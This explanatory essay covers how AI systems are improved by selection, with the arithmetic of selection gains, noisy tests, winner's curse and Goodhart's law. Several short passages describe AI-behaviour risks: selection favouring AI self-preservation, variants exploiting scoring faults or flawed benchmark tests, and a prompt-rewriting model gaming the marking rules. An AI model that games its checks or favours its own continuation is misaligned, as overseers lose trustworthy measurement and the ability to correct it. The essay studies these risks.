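# Improving copyable AI systems by selection: what can be measured, how the methods work, and what selection pressure does

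## What selection requires and which parts of an AI system can be copied and varied

Selection improves something by making copies that differ, measuring them, and making the next copies from those that scored best. People have bred animals and crops this way for thousands of years. It also works on an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the system consists of computer files that contain numbers, settings, text and program code. A developer can copy the files, change some of them, test every version on the same tasks and keep the versions that score well, sometimes within hours.

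A variant is one version of a system that differs from the others in any of these files, and the variants being compared at a given time form a population. The criterion is the quantity that determines which variants get copied. The target is the quality the selector wants, which can differ from the criterion. For example, someone who breeds control software for a walking robot might want a stable walk but measure how far the robot gets before it falls. A variant can also score well on one test by luck, without being any better, so the score, the real gain behind it and the target are three separate quantities.

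### Some machine-learning terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The adjustable numbers in these chains are called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, usually has billions of weights, which hold nearly everything it has learned.

Gradient training is the standard way of setting weights. A program runs the network on an example and measures the error. It then works backwards through the network (backpropagation) to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats with new examples.

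Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward for its results, without giving it a correct output to imitate. When the reward is checkable, a program called a verifier can mark each answer right or wrong. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses an arithmetic puzzle of this kind, in which the model must make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A few lines of code can confirm that 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 is correct, however the model found it. Training then makes answers like the successful ones more probable.

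A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A held-out test is a set of tasks that developers don't use for training or selection. Held-out tests are especially necessary with selection because a developer who tries a thousand variants on the same hundred questions will probably find some that score well by chance. The developer can identify these only by testing on new questions.

### The three conditions

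Lewontin's *The units of selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects reproduction (heredity), and individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. For software, the third principle means that some variants are copied more than others. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) calls Lewontin's summary of the theory perhaps the most commonly cited. The principles don't require genes, so both bacteria and computers can meet them.

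*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses a very simple AI example, a walking robot. Suppose a list of numbers controls the robot's legs.

- For variation, the program changes some of the numbers at random in each copy, so the robots walk differently.
- For heredity, it builds each new controller by copying an existing list, so the offspring of a good walker starts out with nearly the same numbers.
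- For differential copying, it measures how far each robot walked, copies the controllers that went farthest and deletes the rest.

Selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how much each variant gets copied. If the controllers were identical, there would be nothing to choose between. If every new controller started from fresh random numbers, picking good parents would not improve the next generation. If every controller left the same number of copies, the average would drift randomly. How much a variant gets copied is its fitness. Here a formula sets it, which is an example of breeder selection, where people choose the criterion. In open selection nobody chooses one, as when programs compete for memory or processor time and some last longer than others.

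Models that developers share publicly also show variation and heredity, without a planned experiment. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. A typical descendant is a fine-tune, a model trained further for a narrower purpose. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct children had offspring of their own, so copying was strongly differential, whatever the reasons. Members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Blind mutation would not produce that pattern, which suggests that developers tend to change models in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance on the models'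 descriptions (licence, language, task and so on), so the finding may not carry over to weights or behaviour.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the three conditions to AI agents in general, and lists accuracy, low cost and self-preservation as traits that would help some agents replace others. Users want the first two and have no obvious reason to want self-preservation, but the conditions can hold for a trait whether or not users want it.

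### What a digital system allows and an organism does not

Unlike a racehorse, software can be run through the same test many times, and it doesn't tire, age or die. It can also be copied in full, while a foal gets only half of each parent's genes.

Copying a file reproduces it bit for bit, so a developer can test the same individual many times, in parallel, under identical conditions. Qiu and colleagues took chance out of the answers as well. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw; they had it take the most probable word every time. Any difference in score between two variants on the same questions then came from their weights. (The questions themselves may still be unrepresentative, which exact copying does nothing to fix.)

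This exactness applies to copying files. Developers also make successors by training a new model on an older model's output, which is a much less faithful way to copy it. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, trained a network to draw handwritten digits, then trained a fresh network only on those drawings, and so on for fifteen generations. The number of kinds of digit, counting different stroke thicknesses separately, fell from thirty to one. When a tenth of each generation's training data were real digits, all thirty kinds survived.

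A developer can also restore an earlier version of a system. Qiu and colleagues created each variant by adding random noise to the weights, scored it, and subtracted the same noise to recover the original. Instead of the noise, they stored only its seed, a short number from which a random-number generator reproduces the whole sequence. Keeping an unchanged copy also matters in theory. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. Fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall towards zero, because a system that does its own job well may design poor successors. But fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself. Restoring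 backups is probably the easiest way to come close to meeting the second condition.

Copies can also be edited deliberately. The procedure that produces changed copies is called the mutation operator. In biology it makes small, random changes, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. In software it can be an engineer, or a language model that reads a log of failures and rewrites the instructions that caused them. Harris points out that such a redesign can leave the child with little in common with its parent. This makes large jumps possible, but also large failures, because nearly all possible programs crash or do nothing.

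Parts can also move between lineages. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model to give it one specialism. Gilestro trained three adapters on three families of puzzles and merged them. The merged model got 65% of the answers right, against 59% for its best parent. With a larger base model, the scores were 87% and 81%. Repeated merging with contemporaries lowered accuracy. In a separate population of three lineages followed for six generations, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every time fell from 65% to 27%, while lineages that never merged finished at about 80%. Merging with a stored ancestor from three generations back gave 66%.

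Finally, offspring can inherit what their parents learned. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* distinguishes two kinds of inheritance. A robot starts with one controller and improves it through practice. The system is Darwinian if the robot's offspring gets the original controller, and Lamarckian if it gets the improved one. The second term comes from Lamarck, the biologist who believed that animals pass on acquired traits, which they mostly can't. Copying a model's file after training instead of before is enough to pass on what it learned. In Gilestro's lineages, each child started from its parent's trained adapter and then learned a new skill, with some examples of the old skills mixed in to prevent forgetting. Where merging was optional or absent, accuracy on the first skill did not fall over six generations (it went from 85% to 88%). *AI species evolving like organisms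 may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that lists this inheritance and improvement by design among the ways AI evolution could outpace biological evolution.

### The four parts that can vary

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things an AI system can pass on. Someone running a selection programme can group most of these under four headings.

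| Part | What a copy costs | What counts as a generation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 14 gigabytes of storage for 7 billion weights at two bytes each; far less for an adapter or a seed | Change the weights, score the variants, form the next set of weights |
| Training settings | A few lines of text, plus the weights if a training run is to continue from the copy | A stretch of training long enough for the settings to affect the score |
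| Prompts | A page or so of text | Rewrite the prompt, then run the test questions |
| Agent code | Program files, usually small | Edit the code, then run the agent through its tasks |

Weights are the bulkiest part of an AI system, but changes to them can be stored compactly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) builds each random change to a table of weights by multiplying two narrow tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the narrowest version needs 8,192 numbers, while a full copy needs nearly 17 million.

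Training settings are choices such as how far the weights move at each step, or the mix of data. They are easy to copy, but judging one takes a lot of compute because a setting can't be scored until a model has been trained with it.

A prompt is the written instruction that a model receives along with the user's request. People can vary it without access to the weights, so they can do this even with models they can only rent. An agent is a system in which a program calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. That program, the agent code, determines what the model is shown, which tools it can use, what is stored between steps, and when the agent stops.

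For all four, the main expense is usually scoring the copies rather than making them. Duplicating a prompt costs almost nothing, but if the test is a day-long software task, a generation takes about a day, even if many machines run the tests in parallel.

Generations can also be hard to separate. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a set-up in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one unbroken run, and can have its model updated along the way. The agent inherits and changes these parts, but there is no point at which a new generation begins. This is partly why Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for each of these parts.

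### Selection needs a score, gradient training a direction

Gradient training and selection can both improve the same weights, but they use different information. For a model with 7 billion weights, one backward pass gives a slope for each weight, while testing a variant gives only a single score. The score doesn't show which of the variant's changes helped, so selection requires comparing variants to find out.

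Selection can work where there is no slope to follow, such as when an answer is either right or wrong, a program crashes, or a prompt is reworded. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a language model that computes only with whole numbers, which are poorly suited to backpropagation. Selection is also easy to run across many machines, because they only need to exchange scores and can rebuild each other's random changes from the seeds.

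Reinforcement learning is in between. Like selection, it may receive only a right-or-wrong mark for a whole answer. But the model assigned a probability to every word it wrote, so backpropagation can compute how to change the weights to make the words of a successful answer more likely. Reinforcement learning tries out different answers, whereas selection on weights tries out different models.

Selecting among random changes can approximate gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) examines a simple procedure that changes a network's weights slightly at random, then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the result. As the changes shrink towards zero, the path of the weights matches that of gradient descent, even though the procedure never computes a gradient. An evolution strategy has a similar effect. It scores many randomly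 perturbed copies of the weights and moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well, which amounts to following a rough estimate of the gradient.

For a long time, the main objection to improving weights by selection was that it is imprecise and needs many copies. Ingo Rechenberg, one of the inventors of evolution strategies, showed in 1971 that on two simple test problems the progress per step is inversely proportional to the number of variables. This suggested that selection would be far too slow for models with billions of weights. Yet Qiu and colleagues improved models of up to 8 billion weights with only 30 variants per round. They started from models that gradient training had already made competent, while Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch needed large populations, so the starting point seems to matter a good deal.

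### A short history

Evolution strategies began as a way of running physical experiments. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, recount how students at the Technical University of Berlin, among them Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, tried to find the best shape for a jointed plate in turbulent air in June 1964. They changed all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, and kept the new shape only if it was no worse than the old one. This beat both adjusting one variable at a time and a method that followed the slope. In the same decade John Holland, in Ann Arbor, was developing genetic algorithms, which, as Altenberg (2016) defines them in *Evolutionary Computation*, also recombine parents, typically by exchanging stretches of two strings of bits. For decades both methods stayed outside the mainstream of neural-network training. In 2017 Tim Salimans and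 colleagues showed that evolution strategies could rival reinforcement learning at games and control tasks, with networks of at most a few million weights, but interest faded again as language models grew. It revived in September 2025, when Qiu and colleagues varied all the weights of language models and beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods on the arithmetic puzzle with all seven models they tested. Two months later Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, the method with the narrow tables, and ran it with more than a million variants at a time; they report that Salimans's group had used at most 1,440. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning on whether at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds, and *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) works out mathematically why even the narrowest tables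 lose so little accuracy. Language models are now also used as mutation operators, rewriting prompts and programs to produce variants for selection.

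## Estimating how much a round of selection can gain

A developer who tests twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score will usually end up with a better prompt, but the improvement is smaller, sometimes much smaller, than the scores suggest. A developer who knows roughly how much the prompts differ in quality and how noisy the test is can estimate the real gain in advance, using arithmetic that animal breeders and statisticians worked out long ago.

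### Selection and transmission

George Price, a population geneticist, published an equation in the early 1970s that splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. One comes from copying some variants more than others, and the other comes from changes during copying. Frank (2012) derives it in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

Suppose a variant makes up a share q of the population and has some measurable property z, such as its true pass rate. Its fitness w is the number of copies it leaves, and W is the average fitness. Its descendants then make up a share q′ = qw/W of the next population, and z′ is the average value of the property among them. Summing over all variants, the population average changes by

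Σq′z′ − Σqz

Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into

Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

and replacing q′ with qw/W gives the usual form of the Price equation:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/W + E[w(z′ − z)]/W

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the property. It is positive when variants with more of the property leave more copies. E stands for an average over the original population, so the transmission term is the average change from parent to copy, with parents that leave more copies counting for more.

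For example, if three prompts have true pass rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, and are copied zero times, once and twice respectively, the selection term is 6.7 points. If a language model then rewrites each copy, and this lowers the pass rate of the middle prompt's copy by 1 point and of each of the best prompt's copies by 4 points, the transmission term is −3 points. The average rises from 50% to 53.7%, so the rewriting loses nearly half of what selection gained.

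The property can be anything measurable, including correlated traits that nobody selected for. Critics such as Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, and values it because it separates selection from everything else. He also accepts that it can't be used alone to track a population through several rounds. Selection changes the population, so a developer has to measure the covariance again each round.

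Fisher's fundamental theorem, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, is a special case. Let the property be fitness itself, and let copies be exact, so that z′ = z. The transmission term disappears, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

change in average fitness = Var(w)/W

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. In the example with three prompts, the variance is 2/3, and average fitness rises from 1 to 1⅔ if the copies are exact and each type keeps its fitness. Once only the fittest type remains, the variance is zero and further selection can't raise average fitness.

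With mutation, the transmission term returns, and it is usually negative because most random changes do harm. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the balance in which improvement by selection and decay in transmission cancel out. Harris gives a formula for the average fitness at which a population settles if fitness follows a bell curve around a single peak and mutation adds random noise to every number in the genome. If the noise is a tenth as wide as the peak, a population with 10-number genomes settles at about 61% of the peak fitness. With 100 numbers, it settles below 1%. A peak half as high but ten times as wide would hold the 100-number population at about 30% of the higher peak's fitness, so the population does better on the lower peak. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments on viruses have confirmed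 it.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by keeping the unmutated parent in the comparison. But a noisy test will sometimes score a worse child above its parent, so this protection depends on how reliable the test is.

### From scores to real gains

The variants with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky, and only the quality carries over when their copies are run on new tasks.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between variants. If the reliability is 0.4, a variant that scores 10 points above average is, on average, really 4 points above it. Selection intensity is how far above average the chosen variants score, in standard deviations. (The standard deviation, or SD, is the usual measure of spread. In a bell-shaped, or normal, distribution, about two thirds of cases lie within one SD of the average.) Multiplying these together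 gives the breeder's equation:

real gain = selection intensity × reliability × standard deviation of scores

The real gain is also called the response to selection. In livestock breeding, heritability takes the place of reliability, because part of an animal's advantage comes from its feed or surroundings and does not reach its offspring. *The Price equation program* (2018) similarly divides the variance in fitness in the Price equation into inherited and non-transmitted parts, and only the inherited part counts towards lasting change. When software is copied exactly, the loss comes mostly from measurement noise. The equation for the gain assumes that this noise is unrelated to true quality and that true quality rises linearly with the score, as it does when both are normally distributed.

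If a developer keeps only the top scorer, the selection intensity is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for any rank, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) tabulates the expected maximum for larger n.

| Variants tested | Expected best, in SDs above average |
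|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Going from 10 variants to 100 raises the expected best score by almost a full standard deviation, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 0.6 and takes a hundred times as many additional variants. After n tries, another n have only an even chance of containing a new best, because the best of all 2n is equally likely to fall in either half. The margin of improvement also tends to shrink, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off quickly.

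*The power of selection* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that the best of a million draws is roughly as good as a one-in-a-million draw. A common textbook shortcut, the square root of twice the natural logarithm of n, overestimates the gain. For 50 draws it gives 2.80, when the exact figure is 2.25. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it unless n is enormous.

These figures are probably too high for random changes to an AI system that already works well. If most changes make the system worse, the distribution of performance has a long lower tail and a short upper one, and the best of a thousand variants may be well under three standard deviations above average.

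### Twenty variants and fifty tasks

Suppose a developer has twenty variants of an agent. Their true pass rates, meaning the rates they would get on an unlimited number of tasks, average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each variant attempts its own random sample of 50 tasks.

If a variant passes half of all tasks, its score on a random sample of 50 has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points. If the variants' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 7.07²), or about 7.7 points, because the variances add. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, is 9/59, or about 0.15. The best of twenty variants scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so it appears to be about 14 points better than the average variant. Its expected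 real advantage is 0.15 times that, or about 2 points.

| Tasks per variant | Noise, in points | SD of scores, in points | Reliability | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 0.15 | 14.3 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.78 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

If the winning variant scores 64% on 50 tasks, its developer should expect it to score about 52% on new ones, even if the tasks are fair and nobody has cheated. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Better testing lowers the winner's measured score but selects a better variant.

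The calculation assumes that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. Developers usually give every variant the same tasks, which helps because if the 50 tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. If three quarters of the variance due to noise is shared in this way, the winner's apparent lead falls to 8.7 points and its real lead rises to 3.6, as if each variant had attempted 200 tasks of its own. More similar variants share more luck, so using the same tasks helps most when the variants are small changes to a common parent.

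Shared tasks do not remove all the luck, though. One variant may happen to suit these 50 tasks, and the whole set may be easier than the tasks the system will get in use. In the example, the set's difficulty could easily move every score by 6 points. That shift cancels out when variants are compared, but it remains in the winner's reported pass rate.

Reusing the same tasks over many rounds can keep raising the score while the true pass rate hardly changes. A child of the winner tends to pass the same tasks its parent passed by luck, and the next round adds new lucky passes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, scored lower on the full benchmark than on the subset used to select it. Using new tasks in each round, or at least testing the final winner on held-out tasks, gives a fairer estimate.

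### What exact copying adds

A developer can increase reliability by testing each variant on more tasks, as far as the budget allows. In the example, a reliability of 0.5 takes about 280 tasks per variant, and 0.9 takes 2,500.

The extra tests have to add new information. If a model always picks the most probable word, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, repeating a question normally gives the same answer. If the model instead samples its words at random, repeating questions averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the randomness from which questions are in the test.

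Retesting doesn't improve the variants themselves. With a perfect test, the best of the twenty would be 1.87 × 3, or 5.6 points, above average, which is the limit for this population. Exact copies of the winner don't vary, so by Fisher's theorem selecting among them gains nothing, however many the developer makes. Further progress requires a mutation operator that produces new differences, some of them improvements.

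### How much information a choice can convey

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 16 variants takes four such answers, and in general a choice among n variants conveys at most log₂ n bits. That limit is about 10 bits for 1,000 variants and only about 20 for a million. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies the same reasoning to animals. If two of 16 children survive, selection has kept an eighth of them, which conveys at most 3 bits.

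Noise in the scores reduces how much information a round of selection can provide. A choice among twenty variants could convey 4.3 bits, but in the example where each variant is tested on 50 tasks, all twenty scores together contain only about 2.4 bits about the true pass rates.

This is little information compared with a model's billions of weights, but the limit applies only to picking a single winner. A method that uses every score can gain more. Ranking 30 variants, the number that Qiu and colleagues used per round, can convey up to 108 bits, compared with 5 for naming the best. The limit also excludes the mutation operator's contribution. When a language model reads an error log and proposes ten sensible repairs, most of the useful information is in the proposals, and selection only has to choose among them.

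In 1999, the physicist David MacKay compared how fast a population gains information when all new variation comes from mutation and when it also recombines, so that each child mixes its parents' genes. With mutation alone, the population gained at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, it could gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10,000 bits, that is on the order of 100 bits per generation.

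A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose each of G positions is good or bad with equal probability, and fitness is the number of good ones. Fitness then has a standard deviation of √G/2, and breeding from the fitter half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G good positions. Recombination then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores much of the spread, so the next round can make a similar gain. Without recombination, lineages carrying different good mutations compete, and all but one eventually die out.

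*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* put the limit for mammals at one bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction, but according to its addendum, simulations with recombination did not match that limit. Larger gains are consistent with the log₂ n rule because a population has many parents and each one is a separate choice. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general bound proportional to population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies. When the fitter half breeds, this measure equals one bit, so a population of 1,000 could gain at most 1,000 bits per generation, or twice that with two selected parents per child. Most populations gain far less.

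Recombination also helps a population keep what it has gained. Watkins's *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* estimates how long a message someone could store in the genes of fruit flies by selective breeding. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand per position, a short genome that the population holds in identical copies can carry about 700 bits. With recombination and a very long genome, the limit is about 115,000 bits. A stored model file does not mutate, so developers don't need recombination to preserve gains, but they might still want it to make gains faster.

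Whether they can reach that speed depends on how the parts interact. MacKay's result assumes that the effects of the positions add up. *The power of selection* shows that if a trait is the sum of k equal, independent parts, choosing the best version of each part and combining them gains √k times as much as choosing among wholes. With 23 chromosomes, that is 4.8 times as much. A prompt with four independent sections would gain twice as much, so combining the best of ten versions of each section would gain 3.1 standard deviations, nearly as much as choosing the best of 1,000 whole prompts.

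Noise can wipe out this advantage. In the running example, versions of a single section would differ by only 1.5 points, while the noise on 50 tasks would still be 7 points. Combining the four winning sections would gain about 1.9 points, whereas testing forty whole prompts with the same 2,000 task runs would gain 2.5. The effects of AI components also often aren't additive. In Gilestro's experiments, repeated merging with contemporaries made the models worse.

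### Dividing a fixed budget

When the number of task runs is fixed, testing more variants leaves fewer runs for each. The next table shows ways to divide 20,000 runs among variants in a single round. As before, the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around 50%, and the noise is independent.

| Variants | Tasks per variant | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
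| 10 | 2,000 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 400 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 50 | 22.8 | 3.5 |

The real gain barely changes between 20 and 100 variants, so the exact division of runs between variants and tasks doesn't matter much in that range. The worst choice in the table is 400 variants with 50 tasks each, even though it produces by far the highest measured score. With only 1,000 runs, the best division is eight to ten variants with about 100 tasks each, which gives a real gain of 2.4 points.

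More rounds are a better use of the money if mutation keeps producing new differences. Suppose each round's winner becomes the parent of the next population, whose members again differ by 3 points. The total gain from 20,000 runs then depends on how good the children are on average compared with their parent.

| Rounds | Variants × tasks in each round | Total gain if children average as good as the parent | Total gain if children average 2 points worse |
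|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 × 400 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 20 × 200 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 × 200 | 30 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 × 100 | 48 | 10 |

The 48-point gain, which would take the pass rate from 50% to 98%, is unrealistic because improvements get harder to find as a system gets better, and the spread between variants usually shrinks. But the comparison shows how much the transmission term matters. Losing 2 points per round cuts the gain from ten rounds by more than half, and twenty rounds with that loss gain less than ten without it. At a loss of 3 points, rounds after the first would add roughly nothing. Before starting a long programme, it is probably worth making a few dozen children of one parent and measuring their average and spread, since these largely determine how many rounds to run.

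The best number of variants also depends on how hard they are to make. If each one requires a training run, it makes sense to make few and test them thoroughly. Prompts take little effort to make, so a developer can start with many, drop the clearly bad ones after a short test, and use most of the testing on fresh tasks for the rest. Rounds have to happen one after another, but tests within a round can run in parallel, so a developer with many machines and a deadline may prefer fewer, larger rounds.

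Breeding from the top two of ten variants instead of only the best gives up about a sixth of the immediate gain, because the two lie on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.54 for the best alone. Hledík and colleagues note that selecting too hard can raise the immediate response but lower the long-term one, because the population loses diversity. The top scorer is the best choice for a single round, but breeding from several variants is safer over ten rounds with a noisy test, since the top scorer may have been mostly lucky.

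## Choosing a criterion and testing whether it measures what is wanted

An agent that passes more test tasks than its siblings is not necessarily the one that users would prefer. The breeder's equation predicts the real gain in whatever the test measures. How much of that gain reaches the target depends on validity, the degree to which a higher score on the criterion means more of the target. If everything follows a normal distribution, validity is the correlation between the true score and the target, and

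gain in target = selection intensity × √reliability × validity × standard deviation of the target

In the earlier example of twenty agents, each tested on its own 200 tasks, the winner's pass rate appears to be 8.7 points above the average but is really 3.6 points above it. Suppose the developer wants satisfied users, and the share of satisfied users has a standard deviation of 3 points across the agents and a correlation of 0.6 with the true pass rate. The winner's share of satisfied users is then about 2.2 points above the average. The winner of a perfect test would lead the average by 5.6 points in true pass rate, but by only 3.4 points in satisfied users.

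Developers use a criterion because the target is slow or expensive to measure, so the correlation between the two is also hard to measure.

### Five kinds of criterion

| Criterion | Reliability | Validity | Cost | Delay | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked outcome | High for each answer | High for what the program checks, unknown for the rest | Low, unless the task is long | Seconds to hours | Hard if the check is complete, easy if it has gaps |
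| Benchmark score | Depends on the number of tasks | Falls as tasks leak or scores reach the ceiling | Up to tens of thousands of dollars a run | Minutes to days | Easy once the tasks are known |
| Learned judge | Repeatable, but can shift with answer order or a new judge version | Fair for ordinary answers, poor for extreme ones | Low | Seconds | Easy |
| Human ratings | Low for one rater, better for many | Good for what people like, weaker for what they can't check | High | Minutes to weeks | Moderate |
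| Results after long use | Low, because cases are few and much else changes | Usually the highest | Very high | Weeks to years | Hard |

The checker for the arithmetic puzzle that Qiu and colleagues used is close to ideal, because it accepts every right answer and no wrong one. Software tests are less accurate. In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model repairs a real program, and the repair counts as correct if the program then passes certain tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A developer who selects for the last few points on such a benchmark is partly selecting for lucky guesses about what the tests expect.

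Repairs to a benchmark can be mistaken for progress in the models. According to a post listed on the link site Backlist, when the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fixed 31% of the tasks, every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points. Some models gained up to 6 points more than others, so the faults could also have changed how the models ranked.

The test set-up can matter even more than the tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning. The two runs cost $26,000 and $19,000, so testing twenty variants once would cost around $400,000 to $500,000. Developers can also change how they calculate a score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts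 some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2% for the same model and changed it to 2% within hours. The figure for its predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. The ranking stayed the same, but the new model's rate went from about a third of the old model's to about a fifth.

Benchmarks also stop being useful for selection when every variant scores close to 100%, because the scores then hardly vary. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench.

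A learned judge is a model that scores other models' outputs. The most common type, a reward model, learns from pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one. Other judges are ordinary language models that follow written scoring rules. Either kind can score thousands of answers an hour, but a judge may not stay the same. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) explains that the institute had to replace the scoring models for two of its tests because the providers had retired them. A developer who changes judges during a selection programme needs to rescore the old variants with the new judge.

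### Why a good measure can fail among the highest scorers

Suppose the score and the target have a high correlation of 0.8 across all variants. Among the top tenth by score, the correlation is only about 0.48, and among the top hundredth about 0.38. The correlation drops even though the measure works as well as before, because the top scorers have similar scores and most of the remaining differences in the target come from things the score doesn't capture. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of picking basketball players by height. Height helps, but among very tall people other abilities decide who plays best.

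This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the score equals the target plus some unrelated error, so choosing high scores selects for both. The error can be random noise, as in the winner's curse, or a stable mismatch between score and target that retesting doesn't remove. Selection still improves the target, but with any imperfect measure the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest.

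In the extremal form, the usual relationship between the score and what is wanted no longer holds at high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. Similarly, if longer answers were usually better in a learned judge's training data, the judge may keep giving higher scores to answers far longer than any that people rated.

The causal form needs someone to intervene. A teacher who changes the marks raises the average without anyone learning more. In AI, a developer might notice that good agents write detailed plans and then instruct every variant to write them. The plans get longer, but the work may not improve, because the planning was only a sign of something else. Random changes to weights don't act on the measure this way, but a language model that rewrites prompts and has access to the marking rules easily could.

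The adversarial form involves another party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A company that submits models to a public ranking is in a similar position to the breeders.

The harm from error in a measure depends on how often the error is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the law holds only weakly. But if the goal and the error both follow power laws, and very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, then higher scores among the top scorers tend to go with worse results.

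A criterion that is safe for a small search can be useless for a large one, because a larger search is more likely to include variants that exploit rare scoring errors. Suppose one variant in 10,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program that gives it full marks. A developer who tests 100 variants has about a 1% chance of including such a variant. A developer who tests 100,000 will almost certainly include several, and they will all rank first.

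### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest selection procedure is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n selects among answers instead of variants, but the arithmetic is the same, and the selection pressure is easy to adjust by changing n.

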